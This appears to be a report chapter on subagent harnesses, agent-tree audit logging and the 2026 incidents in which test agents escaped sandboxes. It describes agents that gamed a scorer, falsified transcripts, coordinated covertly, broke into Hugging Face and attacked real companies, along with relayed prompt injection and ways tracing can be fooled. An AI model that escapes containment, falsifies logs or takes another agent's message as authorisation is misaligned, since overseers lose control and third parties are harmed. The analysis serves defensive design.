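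According to OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026, which is later than the version Cai and colleagues tested, stopping an agent also stops all its descendants. If a user resets a conversation and OpenClaw can't cancel every subagent, it reports a failure and leaves the conversation in place, so the user can see what is still running.

L3M retires the deepest agents first and works upward. It also deletes each agent's grant, so nothing can run as that agent again. This order alone doesn't stop an agent higher up from creating new children in the meantime, so a harness should block new subagents before it starts retiring agents and confirm afterward that every process has ended.

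The termination invariant in Cai and colleagues' model would make this harder if a harness followed the formula literally. The formula lets an agent stop its children but not its grandchildren, unless it is the first agent. Any other agent that stopped a runaway child could leave that child's subagents running. A better rule would let any agent stop all its descendants but none of its siblings.

All this assumes that one organization controls the whole tree of agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. When an agent works with another company's agent, neither company can stop both agents.

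### Trusting a subagent's report

If a subagent reads a malicious web page, its report can carry the attacker's instructions to the parent agent. The parent can't easily check for this because it normally receives only the report, not the pages behind it. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models obeyed every malicious request from another agent, even though some of the models had resisted the same request when they received it directly.

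Claude Code labels each report as a subagent's output and tells the main model that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user. Before the model reads the report, Claude Code also scans it for text that imitates the harness's own messages and adds a character that makes the imitation read as ordinary text. If the report mentions settings that skip permissions, Claude Code adds a warning.

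Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether a report is malicious, and an attacker's instruction in plain English could pass unmarked. In auto mode, the reviewing model also checks the subagent's work and report before delivery. The main agent's later commands still have to pass the session's permission checks, which are probably the more important protection.

A Claude Code subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as a normal instruction, but no agent's message can approve a pending permission prompt or change a subagent's permissions. Without that rule, an agent could have another agent approve its commands.

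A parent agent can also limit the answers it gets from a subagent. Eisenach and colleagues describe an agent that sorts bug reports, which anyone can write. The agent never reads the reports itself. A small program fetches each report and gives it to a new subagent, which has no files or network access, to check for a certain kind of fault. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear" from the subagent, and treats any other answer, or none, as "unclear".

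A malicious page can still take over the subagent, but it can only change which of the three words reaches the main agent. That gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence per page. The answer can still be wrong, and a false "no" might hide a serious bug. The method works well for sorting and filtering but is of little use when the main agent needs a summary or code.

### What subagents add

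Separate agents can also keep private data away from the internet. In another design by Eisenach and colleagues, one agent can read a company's private source code but has no network access, while a second can search the web but can't read the code. They communicate only by messages, so if the first agent sends a single message of *k* bytes, at most 8*k* bits about the code can leave the company, however many pages the second agent visits. Like a cap on outbound requests, this protects a large database much better than a short access key. The limit holds only if the message has a fixed length and the agents exchange no other information, including through the timing of messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

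Most users start subagents for speed or better results, not security. In November, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*) measured this benefit by having Codex build whole programs with either a single agent or up to 20 subagents at once. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks and scored the programs with tests the agents couldn't see.

Subagents raised the test pass rate by about 1 to 5 percentage points but multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. A smaller set of runs with Claude Code showed similar patterns.

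On one of the benchmarks, the gain came mostly from the hard tasks, where an older model working alone tended to stop too early. In one of these tasks, rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with subagents. But a single agent reached 75 percent when the researchers added a short instruction to examine how the original program behaved before writing code. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

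Subagents helped more when agents could work for many hours on three hard tasks. The group usually overtook the single agent late in the run, unless the group's code broke. One reason seems to be that each subagent starts with an empty conversation, while a single agent with a long history tended to keep making small edits to the same code. A single agent got some of the same benefit from fresh sessions started one after another, which also keeps fewer agents running at once. Subagents also spread their code across more files, which may have helped on some tasks. These long runs cost about $500 on average for a group with GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with under $20 for an ordinary run.

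Low limits on subagents, then, would probably make little difference to users doing everyday programming. The study covers only the building of whole programs, where the parts depend on one another and have to fit together. Research and code review divide more easily into independent parts, so subagents may be more useful there. Many of those subagents would only need to read, which makes it easier to give them narrow permissions.

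## 2026: recording commands across one agent and many

Nobody can watch 85 agents run 850 commands, so investigators have to work out what an agent tree did from records. These can come from the agent's transcript, the harness's hooks and telemetry, the operating system, and the outbound proxy. An investigator usually needs more than one of these sources because each omits something that another captures.

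### One download in four records

Suppose a developer asks an agent to rebuild a website. The agent runs `npm run build`, and the project's build script uses curl to download a font from `fonts.example.com` through the sandbox's proxy. The four records would look roughly like this:

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The developer's request, the command `npm run build` and its printed output | curl, unless the script prints something about it |
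| Hooks and telemetry | The same command, with the time, user, machine and session | curl, because the harness started only the shell |
| Operating-system tracing | The chain of processes from the shell through npm to curl, and a connection to the proxy | The developer's request and the contents of the download |
| Outbound proxy | A connection to `fonts.example.com`, with its time, its size and the decision to allow it | The program and the agent that opened it |

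The harness keeps a transcript of the conversation, with the user's messages, the model's tool calls and their results. The transcript is the best record of why a command ran, but even the conversation in it can be incomplete. For example, *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) explains that the Codex model's reasoning reaches the user's machine only in encrypted form, so the user can't read it.

Hooks and telemetry record much the same events, but as separate entries with fixed fields, which a company can collect from many machines and search. According to OpenAI, Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network proxy's decisions. When ordinary security software raises an alert about a suspicious process, OpenAI's security staff interpret it by checking these logs for what the user had asked Codex to do.

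Operating-system tracing is the only one of the four that records curl as a process. On Linux, the older tool is auditd, which collects events from the kernel's audit system. Newer tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel and have them run at chosen events, such as when a process starts.

The kernel's record shows curl connecting to the proxy, not to the website. To link curl to `fonts.example.com`, an investigator has to match the kernel's record with the proxy's. The port number that curl connected from gives an exact match if both records include it. Otherwise the investigator has to match them by time, which is less certain when many programs use the network at once.

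### Elastic's recorder

Elastic, which sells search and security software, gave hundreds of developers a coding agent, then realized it had no record of what the agent did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the recorder the company built, a script of about 280 lines that Cursor's hooks run at 13 points. These include the start and end of a session or subagent, the moments before and after a shell command or tool server call, and file reads and edits.

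Elastic uses its hooks only to record actions, although a hook can also block them. At four of the 13 points, Cursor waits for the script's response before it continues. The script approves the action before it writes anything, so a logging error can't hold up the agent. If the script crashes without responding, Cursor continues by default. A fault in the script therefore doesn't interrupt the developer's work, but it can let a command run unrecorded.

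Each entry contains the time, user, machine, model, session, type of event, tool, command or file path, and duration, along with the original data from Cursor. At first Elastic stored only the user's identity and the original data, which was hard to search because Cursor arranges it differently for each type of event. Elastic then changed the script to copy the useful fields to the same places in every entry.

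In the first two months, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines, or about 200 per machine per day. The number of actions is smaller, because one shell command can produce three events: one before it runs, one afterward and one when the tool call succeeds. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Elastic's earlier list of tool servers had depended on what people remembered to mention. It now found more than 300 in use, 86 percent of them by only one or two people.

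The recorder has several gaps. Cursor reads its hook settings only at startup, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success on machines that were recording nothing. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, or edit the log before it leaves the machine. On machines that receive the hooks through the company's Cursor account, the recorder captures nothing while a developer is logged in with a personal account.

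Hooks also don't record what happens inside a command. If a build script reads a password file, no file-read event appears, because the agent didn't use Cursor's reading tool. One of Elastic's saved searches looks for commands that download a script and run it immediately, but it searches the text of each command, so it would miss the same download inside a build script.

### AgentSight and the cost of kernel tracing

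*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to connect a model's requests with what the machine then does, without changing the agent's code. One eBPF probe attaches to the encryption library the agent program uses and copies the messages to and from the model in readable form. Other eBPF probes record process starts, file openings and network connections. AgentSight follows each process the agent starts and discards unrelated events inside the kernel to reduce the volume of data.

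It then uses three clues to link a model's reply to an event in the kernel:

- The process is a descendant of the agent.
- The event follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- A file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

For the font download, probably only the first clue, the process tree, would work, because the model never mentioned the font's address and the build might not start the download until minutes after the model replied. The process tree is therefore the most important clue for anything that happens inside a script.

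Finally, a second model reads the linked record and judges whether the behavior is suspicious. In a staged attack, a project's README led an agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the run as a likely attack. One staged attack can't show how often the second model's judgments would be right. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker might be able to mislead it too.

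Zheng and colleagues measured the delay with Claude Code on three tasks:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

The average slowdown is 2.9 percent. The researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without, and a model's response time can easily vary by a second or more. The compilation figure is probably the best guide to how much tracing slows an agent, since compiling starts many processes and depends less on the model.

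Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured how much processor time eBPF recording adds, without running an AI agent. Simple recording programs added 0.8 to 1.7 percent in a network test and 1.2 to 1.3 percent in a test that started programs 50,000 times. They added 8 to 9 percent in a test that wrote 50,000 files, so tracing could add noticeably more processor time to builds that create many files. The researchers rate auditd as less efficient for continuous monitoring because its developers designed it for debugging and targeted audits.

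The researchers are more worried about accuracy than speed. Many tools read the details of a program's request before the kernel has made its own copy. A hostile program may be able to change the details in between, so that the record shows a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. About 69 percent of Linux system calls accept some data that the kernel has to copy in this way. Tools that attach to the kernel's later security checks are more resistant, because by then the kernel is using its own copy. Most of the 13 tracing tools the researchers examined could not guarantee that their records were accurate and complete. This weakness matters mainly when the code is hostile, because ordinary build scripts aren't written to falsify records.

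### What a virtual machine hides

Many companies already run endpoint detection software, which monitors each computer's processes for signs of an attack. This software can record an agent's curl command on an ordinary laptop. But Elastic notes that it can't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's, because the agent works under the developer's account in programs that the developer started.

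Claude Cowork's virtual machine creates the opposite problem. Everything that runs inside it belongs to Cowork, but the company's software runs outside and can't inspect it. Anthropic says Cowork appears to such software as a single opaque hypervisor process. If the build script ran there, the software might record that the virtual machine opened a connection, but not that curl was the program that opened it.

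Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterward, and acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The logs give investigators a record of the agent's actions, but the company's software still can't stop a suspicious process while it is running. If the logs contain only tool calls, they also omit curl and any other program a script starts. A company could install tracing inside the virtual machine, but code with administrator rights there could interfere with it, as it could with Cowork's proxy.

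### From a command back to a person

With one agent on one laptop, an investigator can usually guess who was behind a command. A tree makes guessing unreliable. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, lists what the record of an action should establish: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with what tool, under whose authority and under which rules. For shell commands, the log needs at least these items:

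- the person and an identifier for their first request
- an identifier for the agent and one for its parent
- an identifier for the tool call
- the machine, and the process number and start time of the shell that ran the command
- the permissions in force at the time

The start time is necessary because operating systems reuse process numbers.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for cases where every agent in the chain has a valid identity, but no record connects the final action to the task a person approved. It describes such an action as more dangerous than one with no identity, because it looks legitimate and passes every check.

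Suppose Maya asks an agent to prepare a software release. The agent starts two subagents, A and B, and the harness runs both under Maya's account on her laptop. A and B each run `npm test` in the same folder within the same second. A few seconds later, the proxy records a connection to an unfamiliar host. Maya's company has the proxy's log, a kernel trace and a hook log that lists the time, session and command. To find the agent responsible, an investigator would have to make these joins:

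| Join | Result |
|---|---|
| Connection to process | Succeeds if the proxy's log and the kernel trace both include the port number |
| Process to user account | Succeeds, but the account is the same for A, B and Maya |
| Process to shell | Succeeds, because the trace contains every process start between the shell and the connection |
| Shell to tool call | Fails, because two tool calls have the same text and time and neither entry includes a process number |
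| Tool call to subagent | Fails, because both entries contain only the shared session |
| Session to Maya's request | Succeeds if the harness logged the request with the session identifier |

The investigator can tell that Maya's request led to the connection, but not which subagent made it. If A had read a web page from a stranger and B hadn't, knowing which one made the connection would matter most. If the two had run different commands, the command text alone would have been enough to identify the subagent. Elastic's fixed fields have a similar gap, since they include a session but no separate entry for a subagent or its parent.

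The harness could fix this by logging the subagent's identifier and the shell's process number with each tool call. It could also put the identifier in the command's environment, which child processes normally inherit, but a hostile program could change the identifier there. A stronger option is a Linux control group, a set of processes that the kernel tracks. The recording programs that Houssel and colleagues tested included the control group in every entry. If the harness gave each subagent its own group and didn't let commands change it, the kernel trace alone would separate A from B.

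### Where the chain breaks

An agent launched from the shell as a separate program is harder to trace than A or B, because it keeps its own log. The kernel trace connects it to the first agent because its process descends from that agent's shell. Elastic's hooks also cover Cursor's command-line agent, which produced nearly a fifth of all events. However, they would record the launched agent as another session by the same user. If the new agent belongs to a different product without hooks, its individual commands won't appear in the hook log.

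When a parent process exits, Linux gives its remaining children a new parent, so a tool that looks up the parent later finds the new parent instead of the original. A tool that records each process and its parent when the process starts avoids this problem. It also captures programs that finish within a few milliseconds, which a tool that checks the list of running processes every second would usually miss.

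A process tree doesn't show links that pass through files. For example, an agent might write a script today that the developer runs from an ordinary terminal tomorrow. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces such cases by having the kernel mark processes and files. A child process inherits its parent's mark, a marked process marks every file it writes, and any process that reads a marked file becomes marked. When a marked process exits, its parent also receives the mark. In a controlled test, Agent-Warden reconstructed a chain between processes that was missing from the application's own log. It added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to running time.

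The marks can spread too far. Under these rules, a backup program that reads one marked file becomes marked and then marks every file it writes. A marked file is therefore worth a closer look, but the mark doesn't prove that an agent's data reached it. Agent-Warden tracks only processes and ordinary files, so an investigator would need a separate record of network connections.

*SARC* warns that if a log summarizes a subagent's work as "the agent decided X", it no longer shows who acted for whom. Shortening a long conversation can also remove evidence. When a Codex conversation nears the model's limit, OpenAI's servers compress the earlier messages into encrypted text that the user can't read. An investigator who has only the shortened conversation may not find the instruction that led to a command. A harness can prevent this by keeping the original messages in a separate log.

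### Codex's encrypted instructions

Until June 2026, Codex users could read a parent agent's instructions to its subagents in a local log. On June 5, OpenAI merged a change that encrypts these instructions in a new version of its multi-agent system. OpenAI's servers encrypt each instruction before it reaches the user's machine. Codex stores the encrypted text and sends it back when it starts the subagent, and the servers decrypt it for the subagent's model. The user can still read the subagent's commands, output, file changes and final result.

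Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, objected on Codex's public GitHub page that the change had removed a readable audit trail (*Regression*, ignatremizov, 2026). If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the log now shows the deletion but not whether the parent ordered it or the subagent misunderstood. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) adds that a security team can no longer check whether the parent passed on a password or other sensitive data.

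Vaughan reports that the encrypted system became the default for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra on July 14. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna still used readable messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*. GPT-5.5 had also returned to readable messages after a period in which users couldn't turn encryption off. Several developers complained that decryption errors sometimes caused the encrypted handoff to fail.

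OpenAI has not explained the change. Some users suspect it wants to stop competitors from training models on the instructions, which would be valuable examples of how to divide up a task. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible a reason, since OpenAI's service already encrypts other intermediate data to avoid storing it in readable form.

Remizov proposed that Codex keep a readable copy for the user alongside the encrypted message, and he published a modified version with that option. According to Vaughan, an OpenAI contributor declined the request because the protocol was still under development. In a later post, Vaughan (2026) noted that the complaint was still open on July 27 without an official response.

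Remizov's request seems reasonable, because the people responsible for an agent's actions need to know what it was told. But a readable copy is good evidence only if it matches what the subagent received, so ideally OpenAI's servers would produce both from the same message. In the meantime, Vaughan suggests reading the instructions in the approval prompt before Codex encrypts them. That advice seems to conflict with *Codex Is Still Open Source*, which reports that the text arrives already encrypted and that OpenAI removed the preview. Turning off the new system is more promising, but Vaughan mentions reports that GPT-5.5 ignored the setting.

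### Proving who delegated the work

Even a readable instruction doesn't prove that the agent giving it had the authority to do so. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examines whether common agent frameworks can supply that proof. It assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and derives eight requirements for a system to remain safe. Two of these requirements concern records. One is provenance, where cryptographic evidence connects the authority of each agent in a chain to a person's original permission. The other is a complete audit log that attributes every privileged action to such a chain and reveals tampering.

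The researchers ran LangGraph, a popular framework, with a scripted agent in place of a model. They inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers. By default, the three frameworks met none of the eight requirements. None of them claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to add authorization themselves. MCP received partial credit for provenance, but it can't carry the evidence through a chain of agents. One table rates MCP's audit support as absent and another rates it as partial, so the paper's individual ratings deserve some caution.

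Dantuluri and Sundi also compared nine existing identity and permission standards. Three of them can provide provenance directly, but none provides a complete audit log by itself. A company would have to combine several, and the researchers found no standard way to do that for agents that delegate to other agents.

Their own solution is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. Whenever an agent delegates work, the broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions and works only for the receiving agent. The broker checks the token at every tool call and logs the chain of delegation. Each check takes about 2.6 microseconds. In tests, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

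These tests suggest that the chain is hard to fake, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could use the log to reconstruct an incident. The broker records only what passes through it, so it would log the agent's call to the shell tool but not a curl command inside the build script. A valid chain shows that Maya delegated some authority, but it doesn't show that she wanted this particular use of it. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

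### Keeping the log accurate

Hook logs and transcripts often start out on the same machine as the agent, whose commands can change or delete them unless a sandbox prevents it. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to another machine, using a credential that can add entries but can't alter or remove them. Missing entries can also be informative. Elastic treats a computer that stays active but stops sending events as a warning sign.

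A log can also make changes detectable. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and *H* is a function that computes a short fingerprint, each entry can be stored with

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it. An attacker who could rewrite the whole file could recompute them all, so the company has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere the attacker can't reach.

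None of this helps if an entry is false when it is written. *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?* (Alzahrani and Alaskar, 2026) tested a system for clinical research in which each agent has its own container and a relay passes messages between them. The relay blocked all 500 attempts to get around its routing rules, but it took the sender's name from the message, so an agent could claim to be another one. In all 100 attempts to do this, the log recorded the message under the false name. When the agent read messages meant for others, the log contained no entry.

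Alzahrani and Alaskar then gave each agent its own credential and had the relay log both the identity the credential proved and the one the agent claimed. The relay then refused every such attempt and recorded it under the right agent. This and the other repairs took about 80 lines of code and added roughly 0.23 milliseconds per message. The attacker was a script, so repeating each attack 100 times mainly shows that the result was consistent. Still, a single false entry is enough to make an investigator blame the wrong agent, and the researchers say a wrong log is arguably worse than none.

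### Secrets, storage and alerts

A complete log can also hold secrets, because commands can contain access keys and their output can contain passwords or customer records. AgentSight's copy of the traffic between the agent and the model would include nearly everything the agent had read. Placeholder credentials also help here, because an agent that never has the real key can't put it in a transcript.

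Elastic says it records commands and file paths but not file contents, prompts or model replies. Only the small team that runs the system can read the log, because it shows in detail how each engineer works. Elastic explained this to employees before the rollout and reports no objections to the basic idea. Without prompts or file contents, investigators can't tell from the log whether a command came from a developer's request or a malicious README. OpenAI's sample settings for Codex include users' prompts in the log, which makes investigation easier but a leak more serious.

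Elastic's promise also depends on what Cursor sends. The script stores Cursor's original data so that it captures new fields before anyone has decided whether they are useful. It would therefore also log any new field that contained private text.

Kernel tracing produces far more data than hooks do. AgentSight recorded 3,153 events from six agents working on one project, even after merging related events. Elastic's script deletes local copies after 30 days because the central system keeps the long-term record. Vaughan lists a minimum retention period of six months for systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. The rules for those systems now take effect in December 2027, and whether they cover a coding agent depends on how a company uses it. Companies could reasonably keep tool calls and process starts for months, since these link a network connection to an agent, and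 discard routine file reads sooner.

Someone also has to review the records. Agents routinely read settings files that contain credentials, and Elastic gives four such reads a day as an example of normal activity on one machine. At that rate, an alert for every read would produce about 4,400 alerts a day across 1,100 machines. Elastic suggests looking instead for a sudden change, such as 20 reads outside the project in an hour. This would catch a broad search for secrets but miss a thief who knows where to look and needs only one read.

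OpenAI has an AI agent examine each alert together with the Codex logs and pass its analysis to the security team. An alert is most useful when there is still something to stop, such as a long-running search or later use of a stolen key. A single upload may finish before anyone reads the alert. The investigation then depends on the identifiers the harness and kernel recorded at the time, because nobody can add them afterward.

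## July to December 2026: failures at scale and the controls now in use

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection and installed software from a server inside OpenAI, a setup many companies would consider strict. The test was far from ordinary coding work, since OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software and had left out several safeguards. But few failures of such controls are as well documented. On August 26, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports what its authors found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI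 models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove success, an agent submits a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each with its own task and no permission to contact the others. Many of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

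Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the platform's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

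Most of these agents already had the correct flag, because they had worked out how the test generated it. They expected the scorer to check both the flag and how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents had obtained the flag, so the attack did not improve their scores.

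### One server with three jobs

OpenAI ran each agent's commands in a separate container and blocked direct connections from the containers to the internet. The agents got software packages from Artifactory, a server that OpenAI hosted and that could connect to the internet to fetch them. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out auto-review, its products' system prompts and the classifiers that block hacking in those products. It also didn't monitor these agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), although it did monitor those of most of its internal coding agents.

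The package server was the weak point. Agents could leave messages in its storage with only the access they needed to install packages. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, the server's designers hadn't tried to stop users from communicating, so it was one of Lampson's legitimate channels, and every agent could use it. The agents then reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the server.

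One machine supplied packages, carried messages between agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart, and stood between those agents and the internet. A mirror with a fixed collection, no writable storage and no internet connection would have made it much harder for the agents to exchange messages or reach the internet through it. But staff would have had to add each missing package by hand, which is slow when the tasks vary as much as these did.

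### Nearly ten weeks of warnings

An agent posted the first known message of this kind on May 12, during a training run. OpenAI began shutting the activity down on July 19, 68 days later. Its staff had noticed parts of it several times before then:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know what this meant |
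| June 27 | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had gained administrator access to the package server, which had crashed | OpenAI rebuilt the server, closed the known flaw and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of the server's credentials | OpenAI stopped the test and, the next day, linked it to Hugging Face |

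The break-in of July 11 to 13 isn't in the table because nobody at OpenAI noticed it at the time. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an attack without naming the source. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible on July 5 weren't aware of the board or its significance. Its timeline shows that responders had identified the board on June 27, so the information didn't reach the people who could act on it. The July 5 repair also left the design unchanged. The rebuilt server still connected the agents to the internet indirectly, and they found another way through it within a day of the restart.

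### What the records could show

Investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring tools and the contents of the package server, which held about 20 million files and folders. Roughly 1.2 million of these were messages or pieces of shared files.

Wijk and colleagues checked their transcripts for gaps against the server's copy of the messages. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the order of events. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, partly because containers had restarted.

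Some of the transcripts were wrong as well as incomplete. In at least 96, or about 7 percent, agents had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command or output from the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with these findings unless the two refer to different logs. A harness's log is only as reliable as the program that carries out the tool calls, and some agents had gained enough access to replace part of that program, so a company needs a second record from a machine that the agent can't control.

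Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. The same model had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught it making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### What OpenAI changed

In the first days, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required a small virtual machine for every workload in the affected research environment. It initially denied these workloads all outbound access and later removed the package server from the environment. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model.

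The longer-term design has two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one around the cluster, and is meant to prevent workloads from changing either. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of chains of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The monitoring system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

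An hour would have been too slow for some steps of the attack. On July 11, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials to the board 26 minutes after one of its servers first disclosed internal data. But the preparation took days, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

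These estimates are probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident. Better detection also might not have been enough, because on June 27 an alert worked and people traced it to its source, but the test continued. Requiring responders to pause unless they can rule out danger addresses that failure more directly than a better monitor would.

### Lessons for agent trees

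OpenAI's test system had started all these agents side by side. None of them had started another, so a limit on the depth of an agent tree or the number of subagents would have made no difference.

However, they did begin to delegate work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments through the board, about 10 percent of all assignments there during its active periods. Nine of the 30 agents that the researchers sampled had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Subagents in an agent tree could form similar connections if they share a package server, a folder or a chat channel.

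Narrowing of authority then offers less protection than it seems to. The rule keeps each child's permissions within its parent's, but agents that can pass one another passwords and data can pool what they have. If agents *a*₁ to *a*ₙ share a channel, each may end up with as much access as

*P*(*a*₁) ∪ *P*(*a*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*a*ₙ),

where *P* stands for an agent's permissions, as before. In July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for everyone. Credentials that work only for one agent, or that never enter the sandbox, are much harder to pool.

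Sharing also means that one discovery is enough. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each agent has a one in a thousand chance of escaping a sandbox, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one agent in a group of 1,200 will succeed. A sandbox that is adequate for one agent may therefore be too weak for a large group.

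Some agents also treated messages from other agents as permission. One recognized that it shouldn't attack a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared board with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as authorization. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, but a harness can enforce this more firmly by never accepting one agent's message as approval for another's action, as Claude Code does with its permission prompts.

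Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of the trouble. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board, and agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A parent agent, or the person who writes its instructions, should accept "this can't be done" as a result. A deadline also helps because it gives a stuck subagent less time to look for a workaround.

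### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The earliest cases dated from April, but nobody noticed them until July. The two organizations that Anthropic could contact hadn't detected anything.

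Claude got out because the test environment was misconfigured. Due to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the environment, the machines had an open internet connection, although according to the prompt they had none. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking through anything, and it initially mistook the real systems it found for part of the exercise.

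Misconfiguration is a weaker explanation for what Claude did afterwards. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognized that the system was real but continued anyway. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package after convincing itself that it was in a simulation, and 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour. In the third, a newer research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

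Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model. That seems fair where Claude had been misled and had little evidence to correct it, but not for the runs in which Opus 4.7 knew the system was real. The newest model behaved best, though Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. By September, the company had added real-time monitoring, hardened its sandboxes and tightened controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

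*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) also mentions attacks on websites by Google's Gemini. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reports that in September OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after an agent used the domain name system to reach an outside chatbot. Name lookups have long been a concern in outbound network control, and this agent used them two months after the break-in.

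### Is better configuration enough?

Some of the failures were ordinary. Anthropic could have tested whether the machines were really offline. On July 19, agents took over one of OpenAI's own machines through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. According to Green, OpenAI had left the flaw unpatched for weeks. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that tighter monitoring and controls, combined with better training, can overcome this kind of risk.

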